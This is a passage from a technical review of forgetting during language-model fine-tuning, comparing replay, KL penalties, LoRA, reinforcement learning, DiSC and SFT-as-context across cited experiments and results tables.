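The three ingredients may not work the same way in a model with ordinary pre-training. Palit and colleagues therefore tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 real facts, which started at 87%. One run used invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other used little-known real products and their manufacturers.

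They also tested whether a common shift was hiding the old facts. At each checkpoint, they calculated the change in every transformer-layer weight matrix since the start of tuning. For each matrix, they then removed the single direction that accounted for the most change, typically about 15% of the change's squared size. If most new facts push the weights the same way, this direction should contain much of the common shift.

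| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removal | New facts recalled | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the main direction restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing, so the old facts must still have been in the model. Removing the main direction also made the model lose many of the new facts, but it probably did not just return the model to an earlier point in training. When the edited model knew 34% of the products, it recalled 88% of the old facts, while the unedited model had recalled 73% when it knew the same share of products.

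The model regained the old facts without intervention only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a person's name doesn't help predict a randomly assigned employer, whereas a product's type helps predict its manufacturer. In their account, the shared direction therefore remains useful for products, so training doesn't reverse it. They acknowledge that the two datasets differ in other ways and that they tested only one pre-trained model.

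### When a loss is likely to last

These experiments suggest that a loss is more likely to be reversible when it appears early in tuning, the learning rate is low, and the new data pushes all the old knowledge in the same direction. A narrow answer format or a limited set of answers could do this, as in the model that learned to count objects in images and then began to produce numbers on other tasks too. Lasting loss is more likely after long tuning at a high learning rate, or when new facts interfere with individual old ones.

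Luo and colleagues attribute lasting skill loss to random noise, which continues after the model has learned the new data, whereas Palit and colleagues attribute it to interference between particular facts, which should slow as errors on the new data disappear. In Palit and colleagues' simple network, a wrong answer to an old question was twice as likely to match the answer to the most similar new question as the answer to a random new question, which noise alone wouldn't produce. Both processes could operate in the same model, and tracking old skills long after the loss on the new data has levelled off would help show which matters more.

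It is unclear whether ordinary instruction tuning lasts long enough to cause serious erosion. In the bilingual model, erosion began after about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00006. If the inverse-square rule applied, a rate of 0.00001 would delay it to about 3,600 steps, which is still less than one pass through He and colleagues' largest dataset. But model capacity probably matters too, and a 7-billion-parameter model, about 200 times larger than the bilingual one, may erode more slowly.

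None of these experiments tunes a model on a broad mixture of instructions. Luo and colleagues limit their conclusions to tuning data that is narrower than the pre-training data. When they replaced some rules with new ones instead of deleting them, the model showed a different pattern of forgetting and relearning. Varied instruction data should cause a smaller shared shift in factual answers, because those answers cover many topics. The data still has a common format and an assistant's tone, which might suppress other kinds of writing in the same way. Both predictions are extrapolations from small models.

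### What this means for unwanted behaviour

Developers also use tuning to stop a model from doing harmful things, and then it is a problem if the skill is only suppressed. Jain and colleagues warn that tuning a safety-trained model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove the thin wrapper that keeps an unsafe capability in check. They call for methods that change capabilities more deeply. Luo and colleagues caution that stopping an unwanted behaviour doesn't ensure that the representations behind it are gone, so a safety test based only on a model's answers can miss what remains.

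Tuning for longer is an unattractive solution. It did eventually erode the deleted rules and the unused language, but if random drift caused this erosion, longer tuning could also damage any harmless skill that the tuning data doesn't exercise.

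## Trials of methods for keeping pre-trained skills

Tuning can damage old skills by pushing the weights steadily in one direction, by adding random noise to them, or by overwriting old facts with new ones. Developers can limit the damage in several ways. Each acts on a different part of training, so trying one also tests an explanation of why skills are lost.

### Adding replay to the loss

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as a change in a model's predictions on earlier data. They add a term to the loss that penalises such changes:

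L = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the ordinary next-token loss on the new data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary loss on the replay text. The other is the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' predictions on that text, weighted by the original model's probabilities.

If the original model wrote the replay text itself, both versions have the same target. Write p₀ for the original model and p for the tuned one. Then

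KL = average of [log p₀(x) − log p(x)] over texts x sampled from p₀

The first term doesn't change during tuning, so lowering the divergence is the same as lowering the average of −log p(x), the ordinary loss. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one that appears in the text.

Self-generated text is useful because few developers publish their pre-training data. Marek and colleagues first tested it on a 2-million-parameter model that learned four digit tasks, such as addition and sorting, one after another. Ordinary training destroyed each old skill, but training on examples sampled from a frozen copy of the model preserved them all. They then pre-trained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and tuned it on mathematical text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, and self-generated text worked as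 well as the pre-training data.

### Teaching Llama to write Verilog

Their only test on a model with over a billion parameters used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. To get replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that begins every document, and it wrote text resembling its pre-training data, including the start of a clinical trial report and a Python script. Llama's pre-training data is unpublished, so they also tried pre-training text from OLMo 3 as a substitute.

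Ordinary tuning lowered the average score on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC. A KL penalty on either kind of replay text prevented almost all of this drop. Replaying the OLMo text with the ordinary loss instead caused more forgetting than using no replay.

The ordinary loss and the KL penalty have different targets when the replay text comes from a source other than the original model. If the original model gives the next word of an OLMo document a probability of 0.2, the ordinary loss pushes that probability up, so the model has to learn a second new dataset. The KL penalty is zero at the start of tuning and grows only if the predictions change. The old skills were protected by keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, not by the replay text itself.

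All three benchmarks test knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still follow instructions. Skills from post-training may need more protection. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tuned four instruct models on documents with new facts. Benchmark scores that post-training had raised more tended to fall more after the new tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. The largest losses were in instruction following, maths and code. Those tests require longer written answers than the others, so the type of answer may explain part of the pattern.

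Developers can also replay post-training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that includes some of the model's original post-training data, as well as conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model generated.

### When a model has no spare capacity

Replay can't protect everything if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

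They pre-trained models of this size on English, then tuned them on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pre-trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, heavily pre-trained models never reached the target for Spanish.

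Among models with the same loss after pre-training, larger ones forgot less. But replay made more difference than size. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pre-training loss, so their experiments support a capacity limit but don't measure it directly. Long pre-training might also make a model fragile in other ways.

### Learning rate and training time

In another English-to-Spanish experiment, every model was tuned until it reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting but took more steps, and the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed about constant.

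The benefit of a low learning rate suggests that random movement of the weights causes some of the forgetting. If the learning rate is cut to a quarter and training takes four times as many steps, steady movement carries the weights equally far, but random movement carries them only half as far, by the square-root rule from the invented-grammar experiments. The benefit levelled off below a certain rate, and any forgetting that remains there probably comes from learning the new data itself.

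Adding replay examples to every batch made a high learning rate much safer. The model reached the Spanish target quickly and lost little English. A developer can therefore use the extra computing for replay instead of a longer run.

### Approximate replay with LoRA

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested replay on larger models in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tuned Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks based on those in the BLOOMZ experiments, with a separate run and 1,000 examples for each task. They trained only a LoRA adapter, less than 0.5% of the size of the model.

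They added open web text, trained on with the ordinary next-token loss, and a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. The table shows results averaged over the four model sizes. "Lost" is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks, and "gained" is the improvement on the new task, measured by how closely answers matched the reference answers in meaning.

| Strength of KL penalty | Lost, no replay | Gained, no replay | Lost, one web text per example | Gained, one web text per example |
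|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Replay alone prevented about two thirds of the loss without slowing learning. Using three or seven web texts per example instead of one made little difference. A strong KL penalty also prevented the loss, but mostly by stopping the model from learning. Replay with a weak KL penalty was the best compromise.

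Without protection, larger models lost more. The 14-billion-parameter model fell by 20.9 points to 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 that the smallest model scored before tuning. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the largest. Marek and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, but they compared models with equal pre-training loss, and the Qwen models differ in theirs.

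The two groups also disagree about replay text. Training on another developer's corpus with the ordinary loss helped Qwen but harmed Llama, perhaps because plain tuning had damaged Qwen so badly that even imperfect replay was an improvement. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text but couldn't make it varied enough to help. Marek and colleagues sampled from only the opening marker, which may produce more variety.

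### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) says LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning but calls the remaining losses a critical issue.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports Biderman's finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. BERT, a small model that classifies text, learned several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA.

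The heavy losses Riemer and colleagues found with LoRA don't contradict this, because they didn't test full fine-tuning, which might have done even worse. Marek and colleagues compared both methods in their 205-million-parameter model and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both, a tenth of the rate Riemer and colleagues chose for LoRA.

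Padmanabhan and colleagues give the most useful comparison because they also varied the learning rate. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B Instruct before and after tuning on 5,000 invented news articles. The last row shows full fine-tuning at the learning rate where the model learned the most new facts without losing more than about five points on any of the other three tests.

| Training | New facts | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths | Code |
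|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Full, with KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Full, gentler learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |

LoRA protected the old skills much better than ordinary full fine-tuning, but so did full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. The pattern was the same on Llama 3.1 8B, while the smaller Qwen2.5 3B learned more facts with LoRA than with the lower-rate full fine-tuning. Much of LoRA's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less, rather than from the low-rank form of its updates. Even a small LoRA can do a lot of damage, because the product of its two small matrices is added to whole weight matrices.

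### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised tuning or reinforcement learning. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six benchmarks of existing skills almost unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them.

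In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. For supervised tuning, they used correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
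|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

After supervised tuning on Countdown, Llama's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. The model had probably begun to treat every prompt as an arithmetic puzzle, so some of these drops may reflect skills that were suppressed rather than erased.

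The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.2. Removing the wrong answer and keeping the ratio between the correct ones gives 0.75 and 0.25, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. If supervised examples always used the second answer, matching them exactly would give a divergence of 1.61, although both models would be right every time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

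*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds a similar cause in a simple mathematical model that classifies with a single token. Even when every example is correct, supervised tuning also fits the examples' style, which can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can still lose old skills. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first mostly intact, but when the new target was far away, it too began to damage the first. When the model was a single curve, reinforcement learning lost more old knowledge than supervised tuning did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the best solution for this kind of reinforcement learning keeps the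 old curve's share of probability, but the proof assumes a target that already includes the old knowledge.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues make the broader claim that a trained model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting under any training method. They tested this on a small image network that had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as the one shown, and measured forgetting on pictures of clothes. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

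Supervised training on the correct labels calculated to change the image network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that what a model learns to output can matter more than the training algorithm.

Later results weaken the claim as a general law. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. In all six comparisons they list for their two smallest models, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of supervised tuning, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six. Divergence therefore distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised tuning but poorly predicted which kind of supervised tuning would cause more forgetting.

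Padmanabhan and colleagues calculated eight correlations for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with forgetting measured on IFEval and maths. The four for the news articles were all positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. Three of the four for a set of biomedical documents were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant. These results neither confirm nor refute the law.

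Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why the law could fail. Forgetting depends on how a model's behaviour changes on old tasks, and divergence on the new task reveals this only if the tasks are similar. They prove a limit for old tasks:

change in average score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. If scores range from 0 to 1, answers are at most 100 tokens long, and the divergence is 0.0002, the average score can change by at most 0.1.

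In one study, researchers trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and reading financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models got worse at earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty, which applies only to the current task, slowed learning without preventing this loss. The researchers' own method identifies the weights that changed most during each task and penalises changing them again. It reduced forgetting without using old data.

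The same distinction may explain why a KL penalty on new data worked for Riemer and colleagues but helped much less in the news experiment. Riemer's training prompts were ordinary instructions, which resemble benchmark questions more than news articles do. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the KL law to show that self-distillation with a poorly matched teacher causes extra forgetting, so that argument is only as reliable as the law.

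### Training on the model's own answers

Sampling from the current model seems to be the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, and this caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised tuning. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

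Collecting the model's answers only once isn't enough to preserve its other skills. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After this training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points after reinforcement learning. This is surprising because filtering a model's answers for correctness should give the target with the smallest divergence. But a few samples represent that target poorly, and training on them repeatedly can make the model reproduce those particular answers. The measured divergence was almost ten times that of reinforcement learning.

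In two Qwen models, supervised tuning with new answers generated at the start of each pass matched or beat ordinary supervised tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This method also generates answers less often than reinforcement learning, which does so at every step.

New facts are harder to teach this way, because a model can't sample answers it doesn't know. Padmanabhan and colleagues had each model rephrase the news articles before training on them. The results were unreliable, and Qwen3 8B's IFEval score fell from 85.5 to 49.9 after training on the rephrased articles, but only to 75.5 after training on the originals.

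DiSC, a method from the same paper, worked better. A frozen copy of the model reads the start of an article and predicts the next sentence. The model being tuned learns to match those predictions without seeing the start, so it has to store the missing information in its weights. At a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting, DiSC raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on new facts to 44.2, higher than any method in the table above, while the model's IFEval score fell only to 77.7 and its maths score to 44.3.

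### Showing the original model the tuned model's answer

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) leave the original model unchanged and use it together with the tuned one. The tuned model answers the question first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The original model writes the final response.

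The trial tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks. Eight of the tuned models specialised in maths, eight in code and three in estimating the nutrients in a meal. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Test | Original model | Tuned model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, maths pairs | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
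| IFEval, code pairs | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Format rules in maths questions | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Nutrition answers in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The combination kept most of both models' strengths, even when one question required both sets of strengths. For instance, a tuned model solved a polynomial problem but used a capital R when the user had asked for lowercase only. The combined response gave the right answer in lowercase.

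A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gains. In the nutrition tests, showing the original model its own first answer hardly changed its error on English meals (from 35.3 to 36.6), while the combination had an error of 18.4. Showing the tuned model its own answer didn't restore its ability to reply in the user's language.

The remaining failures mostly came from the original model. On maths questions with format rules, the 7-billion-parameter original often returned only a boxed number, and the combination scored 7.5 points below the original on average. With a 32-billion-parameter original, the gap was 1.8 points.

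This shows that a specialist's skill can often pass to another model through a single written answer. As with merging and partial adaptation, it doesn't show whether the tuned model still had the missing skills. The method also works with an unrelated model. Answers from a tuned Qwen3 4B reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error on English meals from 17.4 to 14.1, which is lower than either model's error alone.

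### Needs, costs and protection

The choice of method depends largely on what a developer has access to. Someone who downloads a finished specialist model can't change how it was trained, but can still run it alongside the original model.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the ordinary loss | Old data or similar text | About twice the computing with one replay text per example | Most general skills in Qwen; backfired in Llama with another model's data |
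| Replay with a KL penalty | Any suitable text, including the model's own, and a frozen copy of the model | Extra passes through both models | Nearly all tested knowledge, if the model had spare capacity |
| KL penalty on new data only | A frozen copy of the model | About 1.5 times the computing in full fine-tuning; slower learning if strong | Most skills after writing tasks, but much less after news articles |
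| Lower learning rate | Nothing extra | More steps, or less learning | Many skills, with diminishing returns |
| LoRA | Nothing extra | Often less learning | More than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, but sometimes little |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that can be scored, and a model that sometimes succeeds | Sampling at every step | Nearly all tested skills, except on some distant or varied tasks |
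| Fresh answers for each pass | A way to pick out correct answers | Sampling before every pass | Nearly as much as reinforcement learning |
| DiSC | Documents and a frozen copy of the model | A pass through each model per document | Most instruction, maths and coding skills |
| SFT-as-context | Both models whenever someone asks a question | Two responses per question | Most of the original model's skills |

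A KL penalty works well with LoRA because switching off the LoRA weights gives back the original model, so there is no need to keep a second full copy in memory. Riemer and colleagues argue that the combination also needs little extra computing, although getting the original model's predictions normally takes a separate pass.
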